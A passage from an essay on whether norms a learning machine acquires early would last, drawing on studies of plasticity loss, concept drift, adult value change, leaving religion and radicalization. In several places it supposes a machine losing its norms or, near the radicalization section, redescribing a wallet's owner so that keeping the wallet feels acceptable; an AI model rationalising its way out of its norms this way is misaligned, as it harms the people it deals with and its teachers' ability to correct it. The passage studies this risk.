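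Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by losing the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a much simpler linear network, although the tasks had not become harder.

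*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode vocabulary. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on eight languages in turn and regularly tested how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this. The decline began later in larger models, and the results suggest that it takes about 1.8 times as long to begin when a model's size doubles. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task were not the only cause.

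A network that loses plasticity, the ability to learn, can also lose what it has already learned, so a machine that can no longer learn may not keep its early norms. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor that never changed. With a standard learning algorithm, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million, it failed on every attempt. If a machine lost its early norms this way, its teachers would find it harder to teach them again.

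The best remedy in that study was *continual backpropagation*, which occasionally resets the units that contribute least to the network. This could erase norms that a machine rarely uses. The method scores each unit with a running average that keeps 99 per cent of its previous value at each update. If a unit were active only when the machine found a wallet, it would lose more than 99 per cent of its score after 500 updates without a wallet, and the method might reset it. Dohare and colleagues did not test this. They measured performance on old material only when they had kept training the network on it.

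Some networks instead learn too much from their first experiences. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 observations before letting it continue normally. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps. In another test, an agent learned poorly because it trained too often on each observation. A fresh agent that started with the first one's stored experience learned quickly, so the experience was good enough, but the old network couldn't use it.

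This *primacy bias* does not mean early lessons last in a useful form, since the agents kept performing badly. The remedy Nikishin and colleagues propose is also risky for norms. They periodically reset some or all of the network but kept the agent's store of past experience, and performance usually recovered quickly and often improved. They suggest that the store acts as a model of the world, so the agent forgets its behaviour but keeps its knowledge.

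After such a reset, a machine might remember every wallet it had found but have to relearn whether to return them, based on whatever rewards the store contained. One agent in the study kept only its latest 100,000 steps, and a machine with a similar limit might no longer have any record of being taught its early values.

### Which norms are most at risk?

A machine that works with people might practise some norms hundreds of times a day, such as waiting its turn, answering politely and giving accurate directions. Other learning might disturb these norms, but the machine would have a chance to correct the damage in its next conversation, as long as people still rewarded good conduct. It would have far fewer chances to practise returning a wallet, refusing a bribe or reporting a crime its owner committed.

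Rarely used norms are safer from changes in reward. In the earlier example, a machine that almost never kept a lost wallet took a long time to learn that keeping one would be rewarded. But this lack of practice also makes a norm easier to overwrite, because the machine gets few chances to notice and repair the damage. Teachers, who would see a polite and accurate machine every day, might not learn that it had lost the wallet rule until it found a wallet.

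### Forgotten or out of date?

A machine can stop following a norm without forgetting it. In *concept drift*, the correct responses to situations change, so a rule the machine still remembers becomes wrong. A machine that has forgotten a norm needs the old lesson again, but repeating that lesson after concept drift would make the machine's mistakes worse.

Statisticians describe the difference with probabilities. Let X be the situation the machine meets and Y the right response. P(X) is how often each situation occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each response is to be right in a given situation. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) calls a change in P(X) alone *virtual drift* and a change in P(Y|X) *real concept drift*.

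Suppose the machine moves from a village to a railway station, where it finds fewer wallets and more umbrellas. The mix of things it finds, P(X), has changed, but it should still return them. If station staff then tell everyone to leave unattended bags alone and call the police, the right response to a given find, P(Y|X), has changed too. The machine might find the same bag in the same place as before, but picking it up to look for the owner is now wrong.

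Virtual drift can cause trouble even though the norm remains correct. The machine may have learned a version of the rule that works only for wallets, so it may make mistakes with umbrellas. If it then trains on umbrellas for a year, it may forget what it learned about wallets. Real drift can also reverse, for example if the rule about bags applies only during security alerts. A machine that overwrote the old rule each time would have to keep relearning it.

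Engineers have built detectors for concept drift, many of which watch for a rise in a system's errors. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) states the usual assumption that a system needs to adapt after real drift because its old rule is obsolete. But errors are an unreliable guide to real drift, even for ordinary predictions. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between the two "rather vague", since it depends on the kind of model and how people use it.

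Norms create a further problem, because the detector needs someone to supply the right answers. Suppose it uses the approval of the machine's colleagues, and the share who approve of picking up a lost bag to find its owner falls from 90 per cent to 40. The machine should change if the station has introduced its security rule, but not if the machine has moved to a depot where the staff keep what they find. The detector would raise the same alarm in both cases, because the figures would be the same.

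Engineers could set the detector to ignore the depot staff and use the answers of the machine's first teachers. It would then stay silent at the depot, but it would also miss the new security rule if those teachers had never heard of it. Replay and elastic weight consolidation would not solve this, because they could preserve the old rule in both places. Someone would have to judge whose approval counts and why it changed in order to decide which changes the machine should accept.

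## How much do people's values change in adulthood?

No machine has yet carried a norm through decades of learning, so the evidence comes from adults, the only lifelong learners with culturally learned norms that anyone has measured. Several surveys have asked the same people about their values for ten years or more. Their answers help to test Byrnes's two stories about growing up, in which people either keep adapting to whatever rewards them or form their habits early and get stuck. Adults' values are fairly stable, and much of the apparent change is noise. Both stories can explain this stability, which makes it hard to interpret.

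### What the surveys measure

Most of these surveys use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten types of values in a circle. Types with compatible aims are neighbours, and types with conflicting aims are on opposite sides. Benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of other people and of nature, are opposite power and achievement. Schwartz calls the first pair *self-transcendence* and the second *self-enhancement*. Security, conformity and tradition make up *conservation*, which is opposite *openness to change*, a group that includes self-direction and stimulation. Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings, so the scores show how much she values one thing compared with the others.

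Of the ten types, benevolence is probably the closest to returning lost wallets, since a Dutch survey measures it with items such as "helpful" and "sincere and truthful". Conformity, which the same survey measures with "polite" and "obedient", may also be relevant. But the surveys show only whether people still profess the values behind a norm, not whether they follow the norm.

Researchers measure change in two ways. *Mean change* is a rise or fall in a group's average score. *Rank-order stability* is how well people keep their positions relative to one another, measured as the correlation between their scores on two dates. Suppose three people rate honesty at 3, 5 and 7, and twelve years later at 1, 3 and 5. The average has fallen by 2, but the correlation is 1 because nobody has changed places. If the later ratings are 7, 5 and 3 instead, the average stays the same and the correlation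 is −1. An AI company should care about both measures, because if a thousand copies of a machine all lost the same amount of respect for property, their rank-order stability would still be perfect and only the mean would show the loss.

### Long surveys in the Netherlands and Germany

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) studied 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. The correlation for each value averaged 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first and the last. The twelve-year correlation was lowest (0.34) for people born between 1980 and 1992 and highest (0.47) for those born between 1946 and 1964.

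Average scores also changed most in the youngest group, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about excitement and social recognition. Average scores for conformity, achievement and hedonism did not change in any generation. The youngest group had only 106 members, though, and the sample left out everyone who missed a survey, about three-quarters of those who answered in 2008.

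*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used the same panel but kept people who had missed surveys, for a sample of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. It also found slow change. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about a quarter of a standard deviation over the eleven years studied. Stimulation and achievement fell by 0.015 a year. Benevolence and conformity showed no overall trend, but both rose slightly among younger adults and fell slightly among older ones. Leijen and colleagues mostly attribute the difference between older and younger people's values to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu mostly attribute it to age.

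Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels that ran even longer. One followed 242 supporters of the peace movement, mostly highly educated, from an average age of 28 in 1999 to 46 in 2017. The other covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, though most took part for only some of those years. In both panels, self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. The changes were modest. Among the peace movement supporters, for example, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8.

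People's rankings relative to one another in the general sample also changed less as they got older. For conservation, the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.46 over two years in their early twenties and 0.72 over four years in their forties. But this survey measured conservation by asking how much people valued a happy partnership and having children, so the figures may partly reflect when people settle into family life.

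Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood. They point out that between 42 and 55 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between the same person's answers at different times. But lasting trends in individuals' values explained only about 3 to 10 per cent of the variation. The rest of the within-person variation included temporary ups and downs and measurement error.

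### How much of the change is noise?

If a woman rates honesty at 6 one year and 5 the next, her values may have changed, but she may also have misread the question or had a bad week. Random errors like these lower the correlation between two surveys even when nobody's values change. The standard correction is

r<sub>true</sub> = r<sub>observed</sub> / √(R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub>)

where R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two surveys, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite research in which people answered a values survey twice, six weeks apart, with an average correlation of 0.75. Few people's values change much in six weeks, so 0.75 is a rough estimate of reliability. With that figure, the Dutch correlation over twelve years rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

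The pattern over time suggests that even 0.59 may be too low. If the drop from 1 to 0.53 between successive surveys were all real change, and the changes built on one another, the correlation after six steps would be 0.53<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.02. It was 0.44. The gap between surveys also made little difference, with the correlation averaging 0.54 when they were one year apart and 0.53 when they were three years apart. Most of the apparent change was there after one year and did not accumulate, as we would expect from noise.

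A simple model can separate the two. Suppose the surveys have reliability R, and people's real values have a correlation of s from one year to the next. The observed correlation after n years is then

r(n) = R × s<sup>n</sup>

Successive surveys were two years apart on average, so R × s² is about 0.533, and R × s<sup>12</sup> is 0.441. Solving these gives s ≈ 0.98 and R ≈ 0.55, so the real correlation over twelve years would be about 0.80. The model treats passing moods as noise and assumes that everyone changes at the same rate at every age, which isn't true. Still, both 0.59 and 0.80 are well above the raw figure, and both are consistent with some people having changed a lot.

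### Do strongly held values last longer?

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians in 2017 and again in 2019. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least important of five values. For power over resources, the estimated correlation between the two years was 0.92 among people who ranked the value highly (at the 80th percentile) and 0.25 among those who ranked it low (at the 20th). For following rules, the figures were 0.80 and 0.34. Seventeen of the twenty values showed roughly this pattern.

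Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it, which makes people more likely to act on it again. In the earlier example of 35 wallets, by contrast, each unpraised return weakened the norm. But the study didn't test whether acting on a value strengthens it. People who care most about wealth may also have jobs and friends that keep rewarding them for it, and a machine that lost those rewards might lose the value too.

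The two benevolence values, caring and dependability, were exceptions. Their correlations were about 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile and a little higher in the middle. The researchers attribute this to social expectations: everyone is expected to be kind and reliable, so people act that way however much they personally care about it. If they are right, the values closest to the wallet rule may depend more on social pressure than a value such as wealth does.

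### Do adults change their minds for good?

A survey that asks the same question three times can show whether people's changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers. In the *active updating* model, she starts from her last answer and adjusts it:

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>

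In the *settled dispositions* model, she starts from a fixed tendency, U, each time:

y<sub>t</sub> = U + v<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is her answer at time t, and v<sub>t</sub> is whatever affects it at that moment. If people are updating, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if they are settled, both should predict it equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the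 third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question.

Most questions gave similar results. About 40 per cent of them showed no evidence of updating, and no more than 5 per cent of people appeared to make a lasting change on any question. Where age made a clear difference, younger adults usually updated more. On whether most people can be trusted, for example, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

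The same researchers later applied a different statistical method to the same questions in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They tested each group of interviewees separately, which gave 536 comparisons. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three groups on only three questions. One was whether people had a gun at home, which is a useful check on the method because changes in gun ownership tend to last.

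These results seem to favour the story in which people learn early and get stuck. Over four years, many of the people interviewed must have moved house, changed jobs or fallen in love, experiences that Byrnes thinks expose people to other ways of living. Yet few changed their opinions for good. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that short panels provide only partial evidence. Drawing on six long-running panels, he proposes a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but major life transitions can still change people.

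Adults could still be learning continuously even if surveys showed their values to be completely settled. In the update rule from earlier, the value always moves towards the reward. If a bad week lowers the value a woman places on honesty, but honesty still brings her the same reward, further learning brings the value back to its usual level. She would look like someone with a fixed disposition, and a survey could distinguish them only if the rewards changed.

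### What happened with same-sex marriage

Public opinion on gay rights comes close to such a test. Between 2006 and 2014, leading Democrats, including President Barack Obama, and some leading Republicans endorsed same-sex marriage. Americans who changed their minds could therefore expect more approval than before, at least from their own party. Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change on all six of their questions about gay rights.

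Public opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. But the General Social Survey panels interviewed the same people each time, so generational replacement can't explain the change found in them. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their views on same-sex marriage, while support for legalising marijuana grew mainly through replacement. They don't estimate how much of the national shift on marriage came from individuals changing their views and how much from replacement. Their method can show that some people changed permanently but not how many, and it would miss a shift that moved everyone equally in the same direction.

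Byrnes uses Americans' changing opinions on gay marriage as an example of how adults keep learning, and this evidence supports him. But gay marriage was one of the exceptions among the 183 questions. Elite opinion hadn't changed as much on most of the other topics, so we don't know how many of people's views on them would have held if it had.

People's habits also changed more lastingly than their private opinions. Kiley and Vaisey found relatively strong evidence of lasting change in going to church, socialising in bars and belonging to a political party. They suggest that other people help sustain these changes, since someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see her the next week. Byrnes could explain this by people's desire for approval. On either account, a machine would be more likely to keep a new habit if the people around it came to rely on that habit.

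### After children leave home

Twin studies provide a different kind of evidence, about how long the influence of the childhood home lasts. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Growing up in the same home should make both kinds of twin more alike. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers usually attribute the difference to genes. In the simplest version of the method, with r<sub>I</sub> as the correlation between identical twins and r<sub>F</sub> as the correlation between fraternal twins,

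genes = 2 × (r<sub>I</sub> − r<sub>F</sub>)

shared home = 2 × r<sub>F</sub> − r<sub>I</sub>

If the correlation at age 17 is 0.5 for both identical and fraternal twins, genes account for none of the differences between people, and the shared home accounts for half. If the correlations at age 30 are 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, genes account for 40 per cent of the differences and the shared home for 10 per cent.

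These figures are invented, but *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern by combining repeated surveys of young twins with a single survey of adult twins. The influence of the shared home on political attitudes grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17, while genes had no detectable influence. Among twins in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, the shared home had less influence and genes had a sizeable influence, which stayed about the same throughout adult life.

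This fits Byrnes's claim that parents' influence fades once children live elsewhere and their innate rewards take over. Critics object that twin studies overestimate genetic influence, for instance because identical twins may have more similar experiences than fraternal twins do. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations for twins' similar political views and found little support for them. But genes could influence people's views without acting through innate rewards, and the data on young and adult twins came from different people.

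A more serious problem with applying twin studies to the wallet rule is that they explain only *differences* between people. If every family in a town taught its children not to steal, and every child kept the rule for life, a twin study would find that the shared home had no influence on it, because siblings would be no more alike than strangers. The lessons that fade after people leave home may be the ones that set their family apart from others, such as support for a particular party. Nearly all parents teach their children to return lost property, so that norm could last a lifetime without showing up in twin studies.

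### Moving to another country

Migration changes many of a person's social rewards at once. Someone who moves abroad at thirty-five has already learned one country's norms but now lives among people who may approve of different things. We would expect her to keep the old country's values if people's values stop changing after childhood, and to move towards her new neighbours' values if people keep adapting.

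Lake and colleagues cite research in which adults' values changed when they emigrated, which counts against the strictest version of the claim that values get stuck. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, however, studies of life transitions such as migration and raising children found an average correlation of 0.56 between values measured one to two years apart. That is close to the figure for the Dutch panel, most of whose members presumably did not migrate. Migrants' values may therefore shift in similar directions, leaving their order relative to one another roughly the same.

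Migration is only a rough natural experiment. People who choose to leave may already place more value on change than those who stay, and a survey soon after the move can't distinguish a lasting change in values from the temporary effects of the move. A better test would follow migrants for many years and compare them with people who wanted to leave but couldn't.

### How far a machine would resemble an adult

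People change less as they get older. The panels can't show whether this is because their brains become less plastic or because their lives become more settled. A machine might not slow down in this way, because its owners would want it to learn new work as quickly in its thirtieth year as in its first, and they could move it to a new job whenever they liked.

If a machine's values kept changing at a constant rate, the changes would add up the longer it ran. With the reliability of 0.55 from the earlier calculation, the real correlation over twelve years was about 0.80 for the whole Dutch sample and about 0.34 / 0.55, or 0.62, for the youngest generation. If people kept changing at the average rate for sixty years, or five such periods, the correlation would fall to 0.80<sup>5</sup>, or 0.33. At the youngest generation's rate, it would fall to 0.62<sup>5</sup>, or 0.09. If a group of machines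 never outgrew that rate, their final ranking on a value would be almost unrelated to their ranking at the start. This is only an illustration, since it rests on 106 young people and assumes that the survey was equally reliable for them. But a machine could run for longer than sixty years, or fit as much learning into far less time.

The direction of change in the panels is more reassuring, because German adults came to care more about others and less about their own success. Smallenbroek and Stanciu connect such changes with the roles adults take on as partners, parents and community members. A machine would have a job but might have no family, and its employer might reward the ambition that people tend to lose.

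People also spend their lives among other people, and parents, friends, employers and courts keep reacting badly to theft long after childhood. The adults in these surveys came from rich Western countries, and very few of them can have gone years without human company. The stability of their values is therefore evidence about learners who have ordinary social drives and whose neighbours kept rewarding much the same conduct. It may not carry over to an AGI without those drives.

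## What do leaving a religion and joining an extremist movement show about norms learned early?

Most adults' values change slowly, but some people change a great deal. A woman from a devout family may stop believing in God at twenty. Researchers call this loss of faith *deconversion*. A young man whose parents taught him never to hurt anyone may join an armed group and kill for it. *Radicalization* is the process of coming to support or use violence for a cause.

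Suppose a girl's parents teach her that stealing is wrong because God forbids it. If she later stops believing in God, she loses their reason for the norm, and the question is whether she loses the norm too. Radicalization raises a different question, because a militant may still say that murder is wrong while he kills people.

### How many people leave, and when

Leaving a childhood religion is common in the United States. In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) used the latest Religious Landscape Study, a Pew Research Center survey of 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024. They found that 35 per cent no longer had the religious identity of their childhood, including some who grew up without a religion and later joined one. About 20 per cent of all adults grew up in a religion and now have none, and another 10 per cent have switched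 to a different one. Since 86 per cent of adults grew up in a religion, roughly a third of those raised in one have left it.

In a follow-up survey of 8,937 adults in May 2025, 85 per cent of those who had switched religion said they did so by the age of 30. Among people who had left religion altogether, 53 per cent said they left before they turned 18, when most of them presumably still lived with their parents. These figures fit Byrnes's claim that parents never controlled most of a child's rewards better than they fit the simpler idea that parents' lessons hold until the child moves out. However, people may misremember when they stopped believing.

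Surroundings seem to make a large difference. JNS's *Pew finds 28% of US adults switch faiths* describes a separate Pew comparison of 36 countries. In many Western countries, 20 to 30 per cent of adults no longer identify with their childhood religion, compared with less than 1 per cent of Israelis who grew up Jewish. But an identity based on customs and company can outlast belief. A Jewish Israeli can stop believing in God and still call himself Jewish, so the low figure partly reflects what the word means. In Pew's US survey, 60 per cent of lifelong Jews said that liking the traditions was a very important reason for being Jewish, while lifelong Protestants most often cited belief.

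### Why people leave

Alper and colleagues asked people who had left their childhood religion to rate a list of possible reasons, and they could rate several as very important. Forty-six per cent gave that rating to no longer believing the religion's teachings, the highest share for any reason. Two vaguer reasons followed at 38 per cent each: the religion wasn't important in their life, and they had gradually drifted away.

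Few people cited the kinds of life change that Byrnes emphasises. Among former Protestants, 9 per cent said that marrying someone of another religion was a very important reason for leaving, and 7 per cent said the same of moving to a new community. But people may not know what changed them. A woman who moves to a new city, away from the friends who expected to see her in church, may remember ten years later only that she gradually stopped going.

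Many people also left for moral reasons. About a third cited their religion's teachings on social and political issues, and about a third cited clergy scandals. A quarter of former Protestants said they were unhappy about how their religion treated women. The psychologists Heinz Streib and Barbara Keller include moral criticism among five typical features of deconversion, along with doubt, emotional suffering, the loss of religious experiences and leaving the community. Someone who learned about fairness in Sunday school may leave her church because she still values fairness and the church seems unfair.

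Childhood experience predicts who stays in a religion. Among people from highly religious homes, 82 per cent kept their religion, compared with 47 per cent of those from the least religious homes. Among people who remembered their religious upbringing as mostly positive, 84 per cent kept their religion, compared with 24 per cent of those who remembered it as mostly negative. Alper and colleagues warn that the second comparison may have cause and effect reversed, since people who leave may come to remember their childhood religion less fondly.

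Studies that follow people over time avoid some of this problem. *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2025) analysed 4,451 people in Germany and the United States. Of these, 502 were measured on average eight years before and eight years after they reported whether they had deconverted. People who left were already less religious before they did so, and weak belief in the truth of their religion's texts and teachings was a strong predictor of leaving. They also tended to be more open to new experience, less extraverted, and less satisfied with their relationships.

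An earlier analysis, Streib and Chen's *Predicting deconversion* (2024), found that people with less sense of purpose and less self-acceptance were also more likely to leave their religion. Perhaps they had been getting less from their religious community all along, so they had less to lose by leaving. Not everyone who leaves becomes secular. *Faith journeys are fluid*, an account of Streib's research by the John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund it, describes people who later looked for something else, such as yoga or meditation.

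### What remains after the belief has gone

The best-known research on what people keep after leaving a religion is *Religious residue* (2021), by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues. It compared people who were religious, had left religion, or had never been religious, which tests whether those who leave become just like those who never believed.

The first study in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) had 3,071 participants from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom were formerly religious. Participants rated how helpful they were and how much they wanted everyone in a group to do well. In all three places, current believers scored highest, followed by former believers and then people who had never believed.

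People can exaggerate their own helpfulness, so the second study gave its 1,626 participants a chance to help. They could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and offer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey. Current believers gave more money than former believers, who gave more than people who had never believed. The results for time were less clear, but among those who agreed to do the extra survey, current believers offered more minutes than either of the other groups.

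The third study used yearly surveys of more than 31,000 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2017. In any year, people were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose their religion and stop. Young objects that many non-religious people volunteer too, so volunteering may last because people see it as part of who they are. It would be more informative to compare how often volunteers who lost their religion stopped volunteering with how often those who stayed religious did. Young also points out that participants in the first two studies answered questions about religion before anything else, which may have reminded believers and former believers to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this effect is unlikely because participants also answered many other questions.

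Later researchers have looked for a residue in other places. A simple ratio makes their results easier to compare:

residue = (F − N) / (C − N)

Here C, F and N are the average scores of current believers, former believers and people who never believed. If these averages are 6, 5 and 4, the residue is 0.5. It would be 1 if former believers scored the same as current believers, and 0 if they scored the same as people who never believed.

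*Religious Identity and Morality* tested this with five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It used three samples of 312, 957 and 2,071 people, and researchers surveyed the third sample four times. According to *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation by members of the research team, leavers scored between the other two groups on every foundation except fairness. On fairness, they scored about the same as believers, so their residue was close to 1.

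The same article describes *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021), which used Schwartz's scheme of values to compare young people's answers over 10 or 11 years, from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. People who had left their religion valued security, conformity and tradition more than people who had never been religious, but less than those who had stayed. For benevolence, the value closest to returning lost wallets, the difference between those who had left and those who had never been religious was not statistically significant.

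*Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples totalling 11,017 people from three countries. Adults who had left religion were more liberal than believers and, when the researchers pooled the samples, more liberal than people who had never believed. In one group of adolescents and young adults, leaving religion also predicted a shift towards more liberal views over time. So people who reject a religious upbringing can end up more liberal than they probably would have been without one.

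The most relevant result for the wallet rule comes from only a conference poster, *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026). The researchers gave 1,304 American adults a questionnaire about moral rules for cooperation, which covers areas such as family duty, fairness and respect for property. They found no significant differences among believers, leavers and people who had never believed. Since there was no gap between believers and the never-religious for leavers to close, the result doesn't show that leavers had lost their religious morals. In the formula, C − N is about zero, so the ratio has no useful value.

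Nearly everyone learns not to steal from several sources, such as parents, schools, friends, the police and sometimes a church. Someone who stops believing in God loses only one of them. In Pew's survey, 78 per cent of Americans with no religion said an important reason for having none was that they could be moral without it. A machine that had learned only one reason not to steal would have no other to fall back on if it lost that one.

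### Does the residue fade?

Former believers might score in the middle because they kept part of what they learned, or because they were always in the middle. Suppose that a devout upbringing raises a person's score from 4 to 6, that a lukewarm one raises it to 5, and that most of those who leave had a lukewarm upbringing. They would still score about 5 after leaving, having lost nothing, but the formula would give a residue of about 0.5, as if they had lost half of what they learned.

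Some evidence supports this explanation. Chen and Streib found that leavers were less religious years before they left, and only 20 per cent of the former believers in the 2026 poster said they had ever been deeply committed. The values may also not have come from religion. Schwadel and colleagues found that people who grew up without religion and later joined one sometimes valued security even more than lifelong believers did. One of the researchers says in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’* that they couldn't tell whether the new religion had taught these people to value security or had attracted people who already did.

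The article in The Conversation reports that the more time has passed since people left a religion, the more they resemble people who were never religious. Chen and Streib likewise found that signs of a religious residue seemed to fade in the long run as religion became irrelevant to people. This suggests that leavers keep some religious values for a while and then lose them. If leavers had simply always been different, their values should not depend on how long ago they left. The evidence is not conclusive, since people who left long ago may also have left younger, when they had less religion to lose.

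Byrnes's account of continuous learning predicts that a norm will fade once it has lost its support. Family and friends may slow the fading. The residue was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, and weaker and less consistent among former Catholics and former members of mainline churches. Former evangelicals may have learned their values more thoroughly, or they may still have evangelical relatives whose opinion matters to them. The results don't show which explanation is right, but a machine's makers would need to know, because they could teach it thoroughly before release but couldn't provide in advance the lasting company of people who share its values.

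Fear can also outlast belief. *To Hell With the Devil*, a survey of 925 people, found that former believers still held some negative religious beliefs. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, an interview study, found that many participants were terrified of divine punishment as they began to leave the Church. One could not shake off the idea of going to hell for leaving, though someone who fully believed this would presumably have stayed. This terror resembles the phobias that Byrnes treats as exceptions to continuous learning. But the interviews also describe later stages of grief and then adaptation, so the terror did not usually last.

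### How people come to accept violence

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski explains radicalization through need, narrative and network. The *need* is for significance, the feeling that one matters and has other people's respect. Humiliation, failure or a chance to become a hero can make this need urgent. The *narrative* is a set of ideas that presents violence for a cause as the way to gain significance. The *network* is the group of friends, relatives or comrades who make the narrative believable and admire those who act on it.

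On this account, a norm against violence can be outweighed without getting any weaker. To use invented figures, suppose that hurting a stranger has a value of −10 for a young man and the admiration of a militant group has a value of 4. The total is −6, so he stays out. Then a public humiliation makes admiration three times as important to him. Its value rises to 12, the total becomes +2, and he joins, even though he dislikes hurting people as much as before. A test of what someone values might therefore not predict what he will do when he wants something badly enough.

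Albert Bandura, whose experiments with dolls Rigoli cites, proposed another explanation, which he called *moral disengagement*. People normally keep to their own standards because breaking them brings guilt. But they can avoid the guilt by calling an attack a defence of the innocent, blaming the leader who ordered it, playing down the harm, or deciding that the victims deserved it or are less than human. A militant who does this may still believe that murdering innocent people is wrong, but he now regards fewer people as innocent.

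In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's poor decisions with electric shocks, which were not real. The students chose stronger shocks for people they had overheard an assistant describe as animals. They can hardly have lost their usual norms in a few minutes. A laboratory is very different from a war, but the experiment shows how easily another person's description can change whom a norm protects.

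In the wallet example, a machine would keep returning wallets but stop counting some people as owners. It might decide that a rival company's staff had no right to their property because they had cheated first. This would look like an ontological crisis, but the militant's new idea of innocence may not help him predict anything better than his old one did. He adopts it because it makes an attractive action feel acceptable. In Byrnes's model, more appealing thoughts last longer, so a machine that wanted to keep a wallet could learn to favour whichever description of the owner made keeping it feel right.

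### Opinions and actions

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, also psychologists, argue that radical opinion and radical action need separate explanations. They picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about the cause at the bottom, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. Someone can be near the top of one pyramid and the bottom of the other. Most people who approve of political violence never commit any, and some who do commit it joined a group for the sake of a friend, for money or for excitement, and learned the ideology later.

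Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors*, combined results from many studies and found that people with radical attitudes were more likely to have radical intentions and to act on them. They also found that social and demographic characteristics, which researchers study most often, had exceptionally small effects.

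Two years later, the same team published a larger review, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021). They tried to explain why most people in the same conditions never radicalize, and why most of those who do never turn to violence. The review reports that experiences and attitudes, which many prevention programmes try to change, tended to have small effects. The largest effects were for psychological factors and for factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control.

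These findings don't show which of the three psychological theories is right, since many things correlate with radicalization without causing it. But they make it less likely that people become violent mainly because someone persuades them to drop a moral rule. If an AI company tested its machines only by asking whether they approved of theft, it would be measuring their place on the opinion pyramid.

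### Can people come back?

Someone may leave an armed group because he is tired, in prison or newly married, and still believe in its cause. Researchers call this *disengagement*. In *deradicalization*, he also gives up the views that justified the violence. An outsider can't easily tell the two apart, because in both cases he has left the group.

The most cited evidence on deradicalization comes from Sri Lanka. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate state for the Tamil minority from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. The government detained those who surrendered and put many of them through a rehabilitation programme. According to the McCain Institute, an American non-profit, the programme offered education, job training and psychological and social support.

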